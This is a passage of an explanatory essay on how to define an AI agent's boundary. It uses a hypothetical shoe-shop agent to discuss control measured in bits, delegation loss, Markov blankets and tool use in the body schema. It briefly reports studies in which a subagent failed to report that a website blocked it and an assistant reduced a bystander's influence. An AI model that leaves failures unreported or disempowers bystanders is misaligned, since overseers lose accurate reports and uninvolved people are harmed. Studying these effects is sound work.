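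Another choice is whether to add capacities up. Twenty people like the original Rosa, each getting separate advice, give the agent 3.8 bits in total. That is more than its own process, its cloud account and its subagent combined, although none of the twenty is inside the boundary. Their capacities can be added because the commands are independent. If the agent broadcast one piece of advice to all twenty, the total would be at most 1 bit, because it would be making only one choice. Totals also treat all bits alike. Separate control of 1,000 pixels on the shop's website gives the agent 1,000 bits, which would make the website more of a body to it than its staff. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note more generally that an agent can have very large capacity over things that matter to none of its possible goals.

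### Shared control

Suppose the shop agent and a rival's agent both have the password to one server. In each round, a coin flip determines whose command takes effect, and neither agent knows what the other has ordered. The shop agent gets its way in the half of the rounds that it wins and, by luck, in half of the rest, for a total of 75%. Each agent therefore has 0.19 bits of control. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the server belongs to neither.

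The server might belong to both agents together. If they agreed on each command in advance, they would have one full bit of control between them, so the pair would contain a server that neither agent contains alone. If the logs record whose command took effect, an observer can also set aside the rounds that the shop agent lost, and the shop agent's control comes out at 0.5 bits, exactly at the threshold.

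Rosa matching the advice 75% of the time is mathematically the same case. Someone who takes the advice half the time and otherwise tosses a coin will match it 75% of the time, so Rosa's own judgement has the same effect as the rival agent. At 95%, she decides for herself in only one round out of ten.

Control need not stay evenly divided between agents. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends empowerment to several agents by having each one treat the others' actions as noise that reduces its control over its own future. In a simulation of two agents joined by a tendon, each acted only to increase its own empowerment. When one agent was stronger, it came to dominate the other, but agents of about equal strength cooperated.

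### What stops the growth

Delegation is the obvious way for the shop agent to grow, but it weakens the agent's control. Suppose its subagent passes each command to a helper, which passes it to a second helper, and each of the three gets 5% of its commands backwards. The agent has 0.71 bits of control over the subagent, 0.55 over the first helper and 0.43 over the second, so its boundary extends two levels down, to the first helper. If each link got only 3% wrong, the boundary would extend four levels, though it would barely include the fourth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does a similar calculation for real chains of agents, in which losing 3% of the user's intent at each step compounds to a loss of about 14% over five steps and 26% over ten.

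Some of this loss happens because a subagent knows only what the orchestrator tells it. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems can build other AI agents, the orchestrator failed to pass on necessary information it had in 29 of 292 builds. This happened in 24 of the 42 builds for one task, reviewing documents for compliance. In one of these, the finished program never received the contract it was supposed to review, because the orchestrator had left out the name of the field containing it. Subagents can also fail to pass information back. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an orchestrator that sent a subagent to the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The subagent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept making the same request.

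Better monitoring would catch such failures, but an agent can do only a limited amount of it. Suppose the shop agent can make 100 checks a day, and a subagent obeys 95% of the time if checked ten times a day and 85% if checked five times. With ten subagents, its control over each is 0.71 bits, and all ten are inside its boundary. If it starts ten more and spreads its checks evenly, its control over each falls to 0.39 bits, and none of the twenty is inside. Its total control over its subagents still rises, from 7.1 bits to 7.8.

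Economists have studied the same problem in companies. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. Losing some control at every level may limit how large a firm can usefully become. Calvo and Wellisz later showed that this depends on whether workers know when they are being checked. If they know, loss of control can limit the firm's size, but if they can't tell, the number of levels sets no limit. In the shop, surprise checks could therefore extend the boundary through more layers of subagents than scheduled checks, provided that the subagents respond to the prospect of a check.

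An agent can also lose things it already controls. If the cloud company closes the shop's account, 0.92 bits of control fall to 0 within seconds, and the agent also loses any subagents running on those servers. The need for maintenance can have the same effect. In another of Tsiokos's simulations, the agent had to spend resources to repair random damage. As damage became more frequent and repairs took more resources, the agent reached a point where no course of action could guarantee its survival, and Tsiokos counts its control as zero from there on.

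Sometimes the cause is another agent that isn't competing. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated a grid in which an assistant moved boxes to increase one user's influence, while a bystander pursued separate goals nearby. Compared with a reference assistant, this assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the conditions, although it had no aim concerning the bystander. The bystander could still act, but different actions now tended to lead to the same result. More capable assistants did not always do more of this harm, and the assistant's objective made a large difference.

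### What is true by definition

Once someone has fixed the threshold, the time span and the way of counting, one part of "the self grows with power" is true by definition. The rule counts a thing as inside the boundary when the agent's control over it passes the threshold. An objector can reject the rule, but once the agent's control over Rosa passes the threshold, no other fact about her could show that she is still outside the boundary.

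If size means the number of things inside an agent's boundary, a more powerful agent can be smaller, so the claim that more powerful agents are larger is not true by definition. The shop agent has more total control with twenty poorly supervised subagents than with ten, but a smaller boundary. If size instead meant total bits, size and power would be the same quantity and the claim would be true by definition, but it would no longer help anyone decide whether a given subagent is part of the agent.

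Everything else depends on facts: whether a new server does what the agent tells it, how much control each level of delegation loses, whether supervision keeps up with hiring, and who else has the password. An engineer could investigate these for a real system by reading its logs. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a way to estimate an AI agent's influence from the text of its interactions. In simple games where the right answer could also be calculated directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. But the method measures actual influence rather than potential control, so the engineer would also have to send test commands to find powers that the agent never used.

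## Checking how far the boundary depends on who draws it

Two engineers could read the same logs from the shoe shop and draw different boundaries without either making a mistake. One measures control one command at a time and leaves Rosa outside, while the other measures it over a week and finds her inside. They disagree because they use different frames, which are the choices an observer makes before asking where an agent is, such as which variables to describe the world with, how long a period to consider and how much control is enough.

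*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. Someone feeling their way through a dark cellar uses a stick to find the wall, so it makes sense to count the stick with the hand, since both do the touching. When the same person runs a thumb along the same stick to look for a crack, the stick belongs with the wall, as one more thing to examine, because the activity has changed.

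### What changes when the line moves

Reinforcement learning is a good place to check how much the choice of boundary matters, because its central quantities have exact definitions. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) starts from a program that plays video games and shrinks each screen image before using it. An engineer can count the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game. The program runs the same way under both descriptions, but some textbook quantities differ, including each action's expected future reward and the best policy (rule for choosing actions).

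A small game, adapted from one of Jiang's examples, shows how the best policy can change. A player picks one of two bags, someone draws a marble from it, and the player wins £1 for naming the marble's colour. In the first bag 90% of the marbles are red, in the second 60% are, and the rest are blue. The player wears glasses so dark that both colours look black.

If the glasses count as part of the player, the environment presents a red or blue marble. The best policy for that environment is to name the colour that comes out, which wins every time, whichever bag the player picks. If the glasses count as part of the environment, the environment presents a black marble every time. The best policy is then to pick the first bag and say "red", which wins 90% of the time.

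This player can't follow the policy of naming the colour that comes out, and that policy can also mislead a learner. A teacher with clear sight could pick bags at random and still win every game, so a player in dark glasses who copied the teacher would learn nothing about which bag to pick. Jiang proves a version of this for programs that learn by imitation, showing that demonstrations of the best policy for the wrong boundary can be completely useless.

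Other quantities, such as the average reward of any fixed policy, stay the same wherever we draw the boundary. "Pick the first bag and say red" earns 90p a game on average, and anyone can check this by playing many times, without deciding whether the glasses are part of the player. In the shoe shop, the boundary doesn't affect how many boots a given set of programs sells, but it does affect whether the agent counts as having done as well as it could. If the product database is full of errors, a company could put it in the environment and say that its agent made the best choices available, while a critic could put it inside the agent and say that the agent could have done better.

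Jiang also analysed one learning algorithm in a way that gives the same guarantee wherever the boundary is drawn. Jiang doesn't recommend this for every analysis, because assuming a particular boundary makes the mathematics easier.

### Finding agents by experiment

The marble game includes an agent from the start, and only the glasses are in dispute. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) asked how an experimenter could find out whether a system contains an agent at all. They define an agent as a system that would behave differently if it learned that its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

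Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and going left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse can learn this, the two figures swap and the mouse should start going left. The experimenters conclude that the mouse's direction is a decision and that getting the cheese is its goal.

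An experimenter has to choose the variables first, and Kenton and colleagues show that this choice can change the result. They imagine three people modelling a thermometer. A blueprint determines what thermometer the factory makes, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | What the method labels a decision | What the method labels the goal |
|---|---|---|
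| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three answers are reasonable. Someone who leaves out the blueprint will still find that a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer, and rightly conclude that somebody decided what to make. The thermometer is a decision in one model and a goal in another, but these labels are compatible, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another.

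The choice of what to include also affects which systems count as agents. If a heater started cooling the room, an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, so by itself it isn't an agent on this definition. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have designed it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. A program that no longer changes after training usually isn't an agent by itself either, but it is one when its training process is included.

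Even the number of agents can change. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common kind of learning system in which one component chooses actions and another advises it by predicting their rewards. A detailed model treats the components as two agents, while a coarser model treats them as one, which makes it easier to see that the whole system has an incentive to influence its surroundings. The method can also merge agents by mistake. When a person and a helpful robot have exactly the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent, because it assumes that different agents have different goals. Anyone using it on the shoe shop would have to watch for this, since a company usually gives its subagents the same goal.

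Part of this dependence may be unnecessary. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), the method finds an agent in a model that includes extra variables for how each part works, but not in essentially the same model without them. That paper instead defines goal-directedness using ordinary variables and treats it as a matter of degree. The modeler then no longer has to decide whether to include the extra variables, but still has to choose the ordinary ones.

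### Abel and colleagues' four conditions

Abel and colleagues argue that even whether a system has agency depends on who is judging. They start from a standard account on which a system has agency if it meets four conditions, and argue that checking each condition requires a prior choice.

1. The system has a boundary. Bohr's stick and Jiang's results show that an observer can often draw several plausible ones.
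2. The system is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, but a wall that falls over does so because a wrecking ball hit it. Whether a model contains such a source can depend on its variables, as Kenton's work shows.
3. The system has a goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of outputting 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A goal that values every outcome equally fits any behaviour at all. Ruling out such goals takes a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
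4. The system adapts to what happens to it. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not if only a change in the program's rule counts.

Since agency requires all four, they conclude that agency also depends on the frame. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

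The argument convincingly shows that people must make these choices, but it gives less support to Abel and colleagues' claim that the choices are arbitrary. For the second and fourth conditions, they claim only that two frames disagree in some cases. Two frames can disagree because one of them is bad. For example, giving a rock a goal would help hardly anyone predict its path.

### Markov blankets

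Another approach is to look for the boundary in statistics. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with many uncertain variables. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent:

$$P(\text{inside}, \text{outside} \mid \text{blanket}) = P(\text{inside} \mid \text{blanket}) \times P(\text{outside} \mid \text{blanket}).$$

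Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) explain this in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* with a burglar alarm example adapted from Pearl. In the graph below, each variable influences those it connects to on the next line.

```
 burglar     cat
       \     /
      movement    power surge
             \     /
              alarm       tinnitus
             /     \       /
   Gloria calls    John calls
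```

A burglar or a cat can cause movement, and movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have promised to phone if they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when there is no alarm. Knowing about the alarm and his tinnitus is enough to predict whether John will phone. Those two variables are the blanket of "John calls", so once you know them, hearing about the burglar or Gloria doesn't improve the prediction.

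In a graph like this, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of "movement" is therefore the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge neither causes movement nor results from it, but it belongs in the blanket because someone who knows the alarm rang has less reason to suspect movement after learning of the surge.

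The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have given blankets a larger role. Friston's free energy principle says, roughly, that living things keep going by reducing the mismatch between their senses and their model of the world. In this work, the blanket is the border between an organism and its surroundings. The best-known demonstration, from 2013, is a simulation of a "primordial soup", which Bruineberg and colleagues go through in detail:

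1. Simulated particles move through a thick fluid and pull or push on nearby particles until they form a blob.
2. The analyst draws a link from one particle to another wherever the first affects the second electrochemically.
3. The analyst picks the eight most densely connected particles and calls them internal.
4. The particles that directly affect these eight, that they directly affect, or that share an effect with them become the blanket. Everything else is external.
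5. Blanket particles that external ones act on are "sensory", and the others are "active".

On a plot, the blanket particles surround the internal ones much like a cell membrane.

### Is the blanket a real border?

Bruineberg and colleagues say that this work mistakes a feature of a model for a feature of the world. A map shows mountains and contour lines, but only the mountains exist on the ground. Pearl's blankets are like the contour lines, an aid to inference. Followers of Friston later described blankets as things that organisms possess, maintain and need to survive. Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Friston blankets" and argue that the usefulness of Pearl's version is no evidence for them. Treating blankets as physical borders requires further philosophical premises.

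In the simulation, the analyst's choices affect where the border goes. The analyst chose eight internal particles and drew links for electrochemical influence but not for the ordinary mechanical forces that were also simulated. A different threshold for drawing a link would have produced a very different graph. The membrane-like ring isn't surprising, since the particles are crowded together and mostly affect their neighbours.

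Replies to this charge differ in how much they concede. *The empire strikes back* (2021) denies that there are two kinds of blanket, and treats them as one idea applied to static inference and to systems that change over time. It adds that people can use the free energy principle as a modelling tool without claiming that blankets are physical things. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) accepts the distinction but sees a continuum between the two uses. It argues that a model's blanket can come closer to a real border as modellers add relevant detail, such as the processes by which a cell makes its own membrane. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that the criticism is too mild, because even if Friston blankets are a legitimate idea, they don't do what their supporters want.

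If we treat Markov blankets as modelling tools, we can answer the charge of confusing a model with the thing it models, but we give up the hope of finding an organism's boundary from statistics alone.

Researchers also disagree about which systems have blankets. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) defends Friston against critics who held that some interesting systems have none. It cites a mathematical result that essentially all systems have blankets, in the appropriate sense, as their number of dimensions grows. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines two standard models and questions the earlier assumption that a system with few direct connections between inside and outside will have a blanket. If the mathematical result holds widely, it removes the critics' objection to the principle but makes blankets less useful for finding agents, since a cloud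 of dust would have one too.

*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (October 2026) tests this worry in a simulated chemical mixture where spots form, grow and divide a little like cells. A blanket defined by the flow of chemicals did not make the inside of a spot independent of the outside. A band 24 pixels wide did, but a band 16 pixels wide did the same for disks of equal size in the empty gaps between spots. So most of the separation came from the mixture, in which influence travels only a short way, and only the extra eight pixels came from the spots. A statistical boundary around something that looks alive is weak evidence unless an empty patch of the same size lacks one.

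### Many blankets, and blankets that move

In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, the philosopher Clark (2017) accepts that organisms have blankets but argues that each has more than one and that they can move. He was replying to the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who argued that the mind ends at the sensory receptors because they form its blanket. A liver cell, the liver and the person each have a blanket. When someone uses a cane, evidence about the world reaches them through it, and the cane marks one clear limit of the system. If they lose the cane, it becomes another object outside the system. Clark concludes that the blanket to emphasise depends on what the theorist wants to explain.

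Hohwy found it unattractive that the same object could be outside one boundary and inside another. Clark's examples suggest this is normal. A liver cell's neighbour, for instance, is outside the cell but inside the liver. But if there are many Markov blankets, finding one doesn't settle where the agent ends.

Movement causes a further problem. Sam Eisenstat argued, in an argument written up by Abram Demski, that no fixed blanket can follow an agent that responds to what it senses. Imagine a physical model of a flat with one variable for the state of each spot at each moment. A robot vacuum cleaner in the hall will go to whichever of two rooms is noisier. A blanket is a set of variables chosen for the whole model before anyone knows how the day will go. If the blanket surrounds the left room at noon, it misses the robot whenever the noise comes from the right. If it surrounds both rooms, it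 also includes an empty room. Waiting until noon to choose the blanket doesn't help, because once an observer knows the value of every variable, all the variables are trivially independent and any set would count as a blanket.

A modeller could avoid this by using a variable for "the robot's state, wherever it is", but would then have to identify the robot before looking for its blanket. The shop agent has the same problem if it moves its programs each hour to whichever data centre is cheapest.

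John Wentworth replied that a blanket doesn't have to be a fixed set of the model's own variables. It can be any quantity calculated from them, as long as the inside and outside are independent given its value. The temperature of the robot's casing is one example, even though an observer must look in a different place each day to find it. Wentworth then questioned this answer, since it seems nobody could choose the right quantity without knowing where the agent is. Demski disagreed, because someone can know how warm the casing is without knowing which room it is in.

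Demski conceded that the original argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must fit neatly into a causal model. Without that assumption, however, an observer loses the model's arrows, which show what acts on what and are needed to tell an agent's inputs from its outputs, as in Andrew Critch's directed version of blankets. One suggested repair is to build a second, coarser causal model in which every change corresponds to a change in the physical one. The objection doesn't rule out blankets for moving agents, but it shows that the simplest version leaves out how to keep track of the agent.

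In 2013 Friston wrote that a candle flame can't have a blanket, because gas leaves its surface almost at once. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) finds that the supposed counterexamples, such as flames and organisms, have moving boundaries, and it describes them with blankets that change over time. It also acknowledges the criticism that many interesting systems appear to have many blankets.

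### Are control-defined boundaries less relative?

Suppose subagent 17 in the shoe shop receives all its instructions in one message queue and sends all its work to another. Given the messages in both queues, what happens inside the subagent is independent of the rest of the shop, so the queues form a blanket around it. There may also be blankets around the whole shop and around the company, and the statistics don't determine whether subagent 17 belongs to the shop agent.

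A control test does give an answer. The orchestrator sends different commands, and an observer checks how reliably the subagent carries them out. If a rival steals the password and starts sending the messages, the blanket around subagent 17 is still the same two queues, but the rival now has control. Control also has a direction, which a blanket lacks. The equation for a blanket still holds if you swap "inside" and "outside", so a blanket around a dog is also a blanket around everything except the dog.

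Control tests also handle movement better. An engineer can send test commands to every machine, repeat them an hour later, and redraw the boundary each time around the machines that respond.

Control-defined boundaries depend on more choices than blankets do. Someone has to list the agent's actions before measuring anything, then choose a time span and a threshold. Blankets also need a threshold in practice, because real systems are rarely exactly independent, but they don't require anyone to say what the agent can do. Once someone has made the choices that control requires, its boundary is less ambiguous than a blanket's. Bad choices are also easier to catch. If a modeller wrongly lists an outside schedule among the agent's actions, as in Tsiokos's simulations, an experimenter can expose the mistake by trying to change the schedule.

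### Relative without being arbitrary

The measurements in those simulations depend on what counts as outside, how coarse the description is, how far ahead to look and how the system maintains itself. Tsiokos denies that this is an arbitrary effect of the observer, because these choices specify the level at which the agent exists, and the results at that level are then fixed. Being relative is different from being arbitrary, which means that there is no good reason to prefer one option to another. For example, a passenger asleep on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not moving relative to the seat, but someone who says the passenger is doing 300 relative to the track is wrong.

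Abel and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They suggest developing Dennett's idea that people should treat a system as an agent when doing so helps them predict or explain it. In the shoe shop, for example, one engineer might count only the original program as the agent and predict that switching it off will stop all sales. Another might count the forty subagents too and predict that sales will continue. If the company switches off the original program and the boots keep selling, the second frame is better for deciding what to shut down.

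Prediction alone would favour frames that include too much. A third engineer could count every computer in the data centre, including those of other customers, and would also correctly predict that switching everything off stops the shop. That frame is worse because it adds thousands of machines that make no difference. Bruineberg and colleagues explain that statisticians face the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity when they choose between models, and that which facts matter depends on the question.

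The variables should also be things that people can measure and change, as Kenton and colleagues advise modellers, because otherwise it is unclear what causes what. "Which programs hold the password" meets this standard, since an engineer can look this up and revoke a program's access. "How loyal the subagents are" doesn't, unless someone first says how to test loyalty.

The 2026 experiment with chemical spots suggests also testing the frame on something that shouldn't contain an agent. The engineer could pick twenty servers at random from unrelated customers and measure how well the shop agent controls them. If they also fall inside the boundary, the frame is probably detecting something common to the whole data centre, such as a shared power supply, and provides little information about the shop agent.

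An engineer can also try several reasonable frames and check which results hold in all of them. With the invented figures used earlier, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.7 bits puts the subagent inside the boundary and leaves Rosa outside until she changes her habits, so an engineer can rely on that result more than on one that holds only at exactly 0.5 bits. A company under investigation has a reason to look for the one frame that clears it, so it should have to state its frame before anyone knows the result.

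Even after these checks, there can be more than one good frame. A doctor treating a diseased liver and a biologist studying one of its cells draw different boundaries, and neither would work better with the other's.

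## Deciding whether a tool has become part of the body

Bohr grouped the stick with the hand because the person in the cellar was using it to feel for the wall. He made that choice as an outside observer, but the person's brain may make a similar one. To steer an arm, a brain needs a record of the arm's length and current position. Neurologists call this record the body schema, a largely unconscious model of the body's shape and position that guides movement. If using a stick made it part of the body schema, a scientist could find where a person ends by measuring the person, and the answer would depend less on the scientist's choice of frame.

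Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, trace the idea that a tool can become part of the body to a 1911 lecture by the neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes. Head and Holmes suggested that the body schema could absorb any object that matters for a person's movements, even the feather on a woman's hat. Makin and Krakauer don't believe this, but many researchers do, mainly because of some experiments on monkeys.

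### Monkeys with rakes

In *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones*, Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura (1996) trained macaques to pull in distant food with a rake. They then recorded from single neurons in a part of the brain where signals from touch and sight come together. Many of these neurons fired both when something touched the monkey's hand and when something moved near it.

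A neuron's visual receptive field is the region of space in which a moving object makes the neuron fire. To find it, an experimenter moves a small object, usually a piece of food, around in front of the monkey and marks a dot wherever the neuron fires at more than twice its resting rate. The field is where the dots cluster. For these neurons, the field moved with the hand but stayed in place when the monkey moved only its eyes.

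*Tools for the body (schema)* (Maravita and Iriki, 2004) reports that training monkeys to pull in food with a rake took about two weeks. Before a monkey used the rake, some neurons had visual receptive fields around the hand. After five minutes of pulling in food, those fields covered the whole length of the rake. Other neurons responded to touch on the shoulder or neck, and in the same five minutes their visual fields grew from everywhere the arm could reach to everywhere the rake could reach. Neurons that responded to touch on the fingers did not change, perhaps because a rake helps with reaching but not with pinching.

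When a monkey only held the rake, the fields did not grow. A test of potential control, such as empowerment, would give nearly the same result whether the monkey was holding the rake or using it, because a monkey holding a rake could start using it at any moment.

In a follow-up study, *Self-images in the video monitor coded by monkey intraparietal neurons* (2001), Iriki, Tanaka and colleagues hid the monkeys' hands under a panel and showed them on a video screen. The monkeys learned to pick up food by watching the screen, but only if the picture had no delay. Robots that find their own bodies by timing rely on a similar cue. The researchers isolated 2,560 neurons in four monkeys and analysed the 261 that responded to both touch and sight. Of these, 227 had visual receptive fields around the hand when the monkey could see it directly. With the panel closed, 62 of the 227 had fields around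 the picture of the hand.

The monkey might still have heard or felt the food approaching its real hand. To rule this out, Iriki and colleagues moved the food in a neighbouring room and added its image to the screen, and 46 of the 62 neurons still responded. When they enlarged, shrank or shifted the picture of the hand, the fields of all 46 changed to match, although the real hand had not moved. When they erased everything in the picture except a bright spot at the tip of the rake, some fields formed around that spot, much as a computer user might treat a cursor as a fingertip.

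The monkeys behaved as if the picture showed their own hands. When a laser spot appeared on the hand in the picture, they tried to pick it off with the other hand, and they tried to pull their hands away from an image of a snake. But a picture on a screen isn't part of a monkey, just as Nico's reflection wasn't part of Nico. The fields seem to follow whatever the monkey uses to guide its hand, even something nobody would count as part of its body.

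### Patients and healthy people

Some of the evidence in humans comes from people with brain damage. Maravita and Iriki describe a patient, P.P., who ignored things on her left if they were close to her, so she marked the middle of a nearby line too far to the right. When the line was out of reach and she used a laser pointer, she marked the middle correctly. When she used a long stick at the same distance, she marked too far to the right again. Apparently the stick made her brain treat far things as near.

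Another patient, B.V., often failed to notice a touch on the left hand if a light appeared near the right hand at the same moment. Lights farther away had less effect, but the effect grew when B.V. reached out and touched the far position with a stick. A stick lying on the table away from the hand made no difference.

Researchers have also tested healthy people after they put the tool down. In *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema*, Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues (2009) had people use a mechanical grabber that lengthened the arm. Afterwards, the participants reached more slowly with the bare hand, and Dolgin, in *Tool use alters brain's map of body*, reported that their movements resembled those of people with naturally longer arms. In a separate test, an experimenter touched a volunteer's arm and the volunteer pointed with the other hand to the spot above the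 touch. After using the grabber, volunteers pointed as if the distance from elbow to wrist, and from elbow to fingertip, had grown, according to National Geographic's *Brain treats tools as temporary body parts*. The change lasted at least 10 to 15 minutes.

Sposito, Bolognini and colleagues (2012), in *Extension of perceived arm length following tool-use*, asked people to point to the middle of their forearm. After practising with a 60 cm tool for 15 minutes, people pointed closer to the hand, as they would if the forearm seemed longer. A 20 cm tool did not have this effect. Canzoneri, Ubaldi and colleagues (2013), in *Tool-use reshapes the boundaries of body and peripersonal space representations*, found that after using a metre-long tool, people felt their forearm was longer and narrower, more like the tool. Using the tool also extended the space around the arm, but just pointing at distant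 things did not.

Together these studies make a reasonable case that using a long tool affects how people judge and move their arms. This doesn't show that the tool has become part of the arm, because the brain could adjust how it judges and moves the arm to suit the tool without treating the tool as part of the arm. Similarly, someone who has just worn heavy boots for an hour walks oddly in bare feet, but few people would conclude that the boots had become part of the legs.

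### Longer or shorter?

Another common test measures touch. The experimenter presses two points against a person's forearm, out of sight, and the person says how far apart they feel. In *Emergence of sense of body ownership but not agency during virtual tool-use*, Jahanian Najafabadi, Küster and colleagues (2023) used this test on 34 people who had practised with a virtual gripper that appeared, through a headset, to be attached to the hand. They predicted that points along the arm would feel closer together afterwards, and found a small change in that direction. The change was not robust, and it disappeared in a fuller analysis that accounted for the type of feedback and the stage of the experiment.

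A shorter distance suggests a shorter arm, whereas Cardinali's and Sposito's volunteers behaved as if their arms had become longer. Jahanian Najafabadi and colleagues explain the shortening by supposing that the brain's map of the arm has a fixed size, so the tool leaves less room for the arm. Lengthening is usually explained by the map stretching to include the tool. Either explanation could be right in a particular case. But if a longer arm and a shorter arm both show that the tool has been absorbed, only an arm whose perceived length stays exactly the same could count against absorption.

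In *Practice-dependent changes in body representation but not in reaching distance*, Jahanian Najafabadi and Kayser (2026) tested how much practice the effect needs. Thirty-two people used a virtual grabber for blocks of 30, 60, 90 and 120 trials, and estimated the distance between touches before and after each block.

| Trials of practice | Average change in the estimated distance |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2.60 mm shorter |
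| 60 | 0.60 mm shorter |
| 90 | 0.84 mm shorter |
| 120 | 5.66 mm shorter |

Only the change after 120 trials was statistically reliable, but when the researchers compared the four changes directly, their sizes did not differ significantly. The results therefore don't show that a tool needs about 120 uses to join the body. Everyone used the tool, so there was no comparison group for measuring how far the estimates would have moved without it. The estimates became more accurate overall, which we might expect from people repeating the same test.

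The same people judged how far away they could touch a ball with an outstretched arm. Their estimates fell by about 2 cm, regardless of how much they had practised. The estimates should have risen if the grabber had lengthened the arm in their minds.

### The case against incorporation

Makin and Krakauer first question the monkey experiments. The experimenters moved food around, so a neuron that fired as the food approached might have been signalling that food was coming. When the experimenters used bait that the monkeys couldn't eat, the visual responses disappeared. The monkeys might also have been tensing their muscles, getting ready to grab. Their hands were still, but nobody recorded small muscle movements. The theory also predicts that the field should grow by about the length of the rake, but the 1996 study did not precisely measure how much the fields changed.

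The comparison between using and holding the rake doesn't fully answer this. Food was present in both conditions, but a monkey that has just spent five minutes raking in distant food has more reason to expect some than a monkey that has only held the rake. The video experiment is harder to dismiss, because general excitement about food wouldn't make a neuron's field shrink when the picture of the hand shrinks. Still, the monkeys had learned to find their hands on the screen, and food near a hand is food the monkey is about to eat.

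Makin and Krakauer also object that these neurons respond to the space around the hand, so they don't directly show how the brain represents the hand itself or the tool. The same objection applies to much of the human work. In one widely used task, people feel a vibration on the thumb or finger and have to say which, while ignoring a flash of light. Flashes near the hand interfere more than distant ones, and flashes at the tip of a tool can interfere as if they were near the hand. Taken together, seven experiments with this task show small effects, had too little statistical power to be reliable, and don't support a literal extension of the space around the hand. In some experiments, flashes interfered more at the tip of the tool than halfway along it, which shouldn't happen if the tool simply lengthened the arm.

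A further study found that the brain locates a touch on a hand-held stick in much the same way as it locates a touch on the arm. Makin and Krakauer reply that this similarity isn't surprising, because the information comes through touch receptors in the hand anyway. The participants were also only gripping the stick and had not used it as a tool.

Bell and Macuga (2022), in *Knowing Your Boundaries*, tested whether the arm-length results hold for a different task. In most experiments, people repeat one simple movement. Bell and Macuga had them gather and sort objects quickly with a tool, then gave them the forearm-midpoint test and the touch-distance test. Neither test showed a change. Failing to find an effect can mean that a study was too small, but Bell and Macuga used Bayesian statistics, which can also measure support for there being no effect, and found considerable support for it.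 They suggest that some of the evidence for incorporation comes from peculiarities of the simple tasks.

*Body Schema plasticity of the arm* (Zigrino, Zivi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 31 experiments on the body schema, which used at least a dozen different tasks. Researchers also define the body schema differently, which makes the results hard to compare. In one experiment, people who trained with a rake incorporated it into their schema of the hand but not of the foot. In another, people were quicker to tell left hands from right in pictures of hands holding phones, and the researchers concluded that smartphones become part of the body schema. Familiarity with the sight of a hand holding a phone could produce the same result.

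### Artificial limbs

A prosthetic arm should be the object most likely to become part of the body. It replaces a body part, may look like a hand, and may be worn for more than eight hours a day. Yet only about 45% of arm amputees choose to use theirs regularly, and a popular explanation is that the prosthesis doesn't feel like part of them.

In *Is an artificial limb embodied as a hand?*, Maimon-Mor and Makin (2020) looked for incorporation with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. They scanned 32 people with a missing hand, whose use of prostheses varied widely, and 24 people with two hands. Participants saw pictures of hands, tools, cosmetic prostheses that look like hands, and "active" prostheses for gripping, such as hooks. In each person, the researchers chose a part of the visual brain that responds strongly to bodies and compared the patterns of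 activity that the pictures produced there. More similar patterns mean that the region processes the two things more similarly.

In people with two hands, the patterns followed what the objects look like, with cosmetic prostheses close to hands and hooks close to tools. In people with a missing hand, the two kinds of prosthesis were closer to each other than to hands or tools, as if they had become a category of their own. This effect was stronger in people who used a prosthesis more in daily life (correlation 0.43), but daily use did not correlate with how hand-like the patterns for prostheses were (−0.03). When people with a missing hand saw their *own* prosthesis, the pattern was further from that of a hand than it was when two-handed people saw a similar-looking one.

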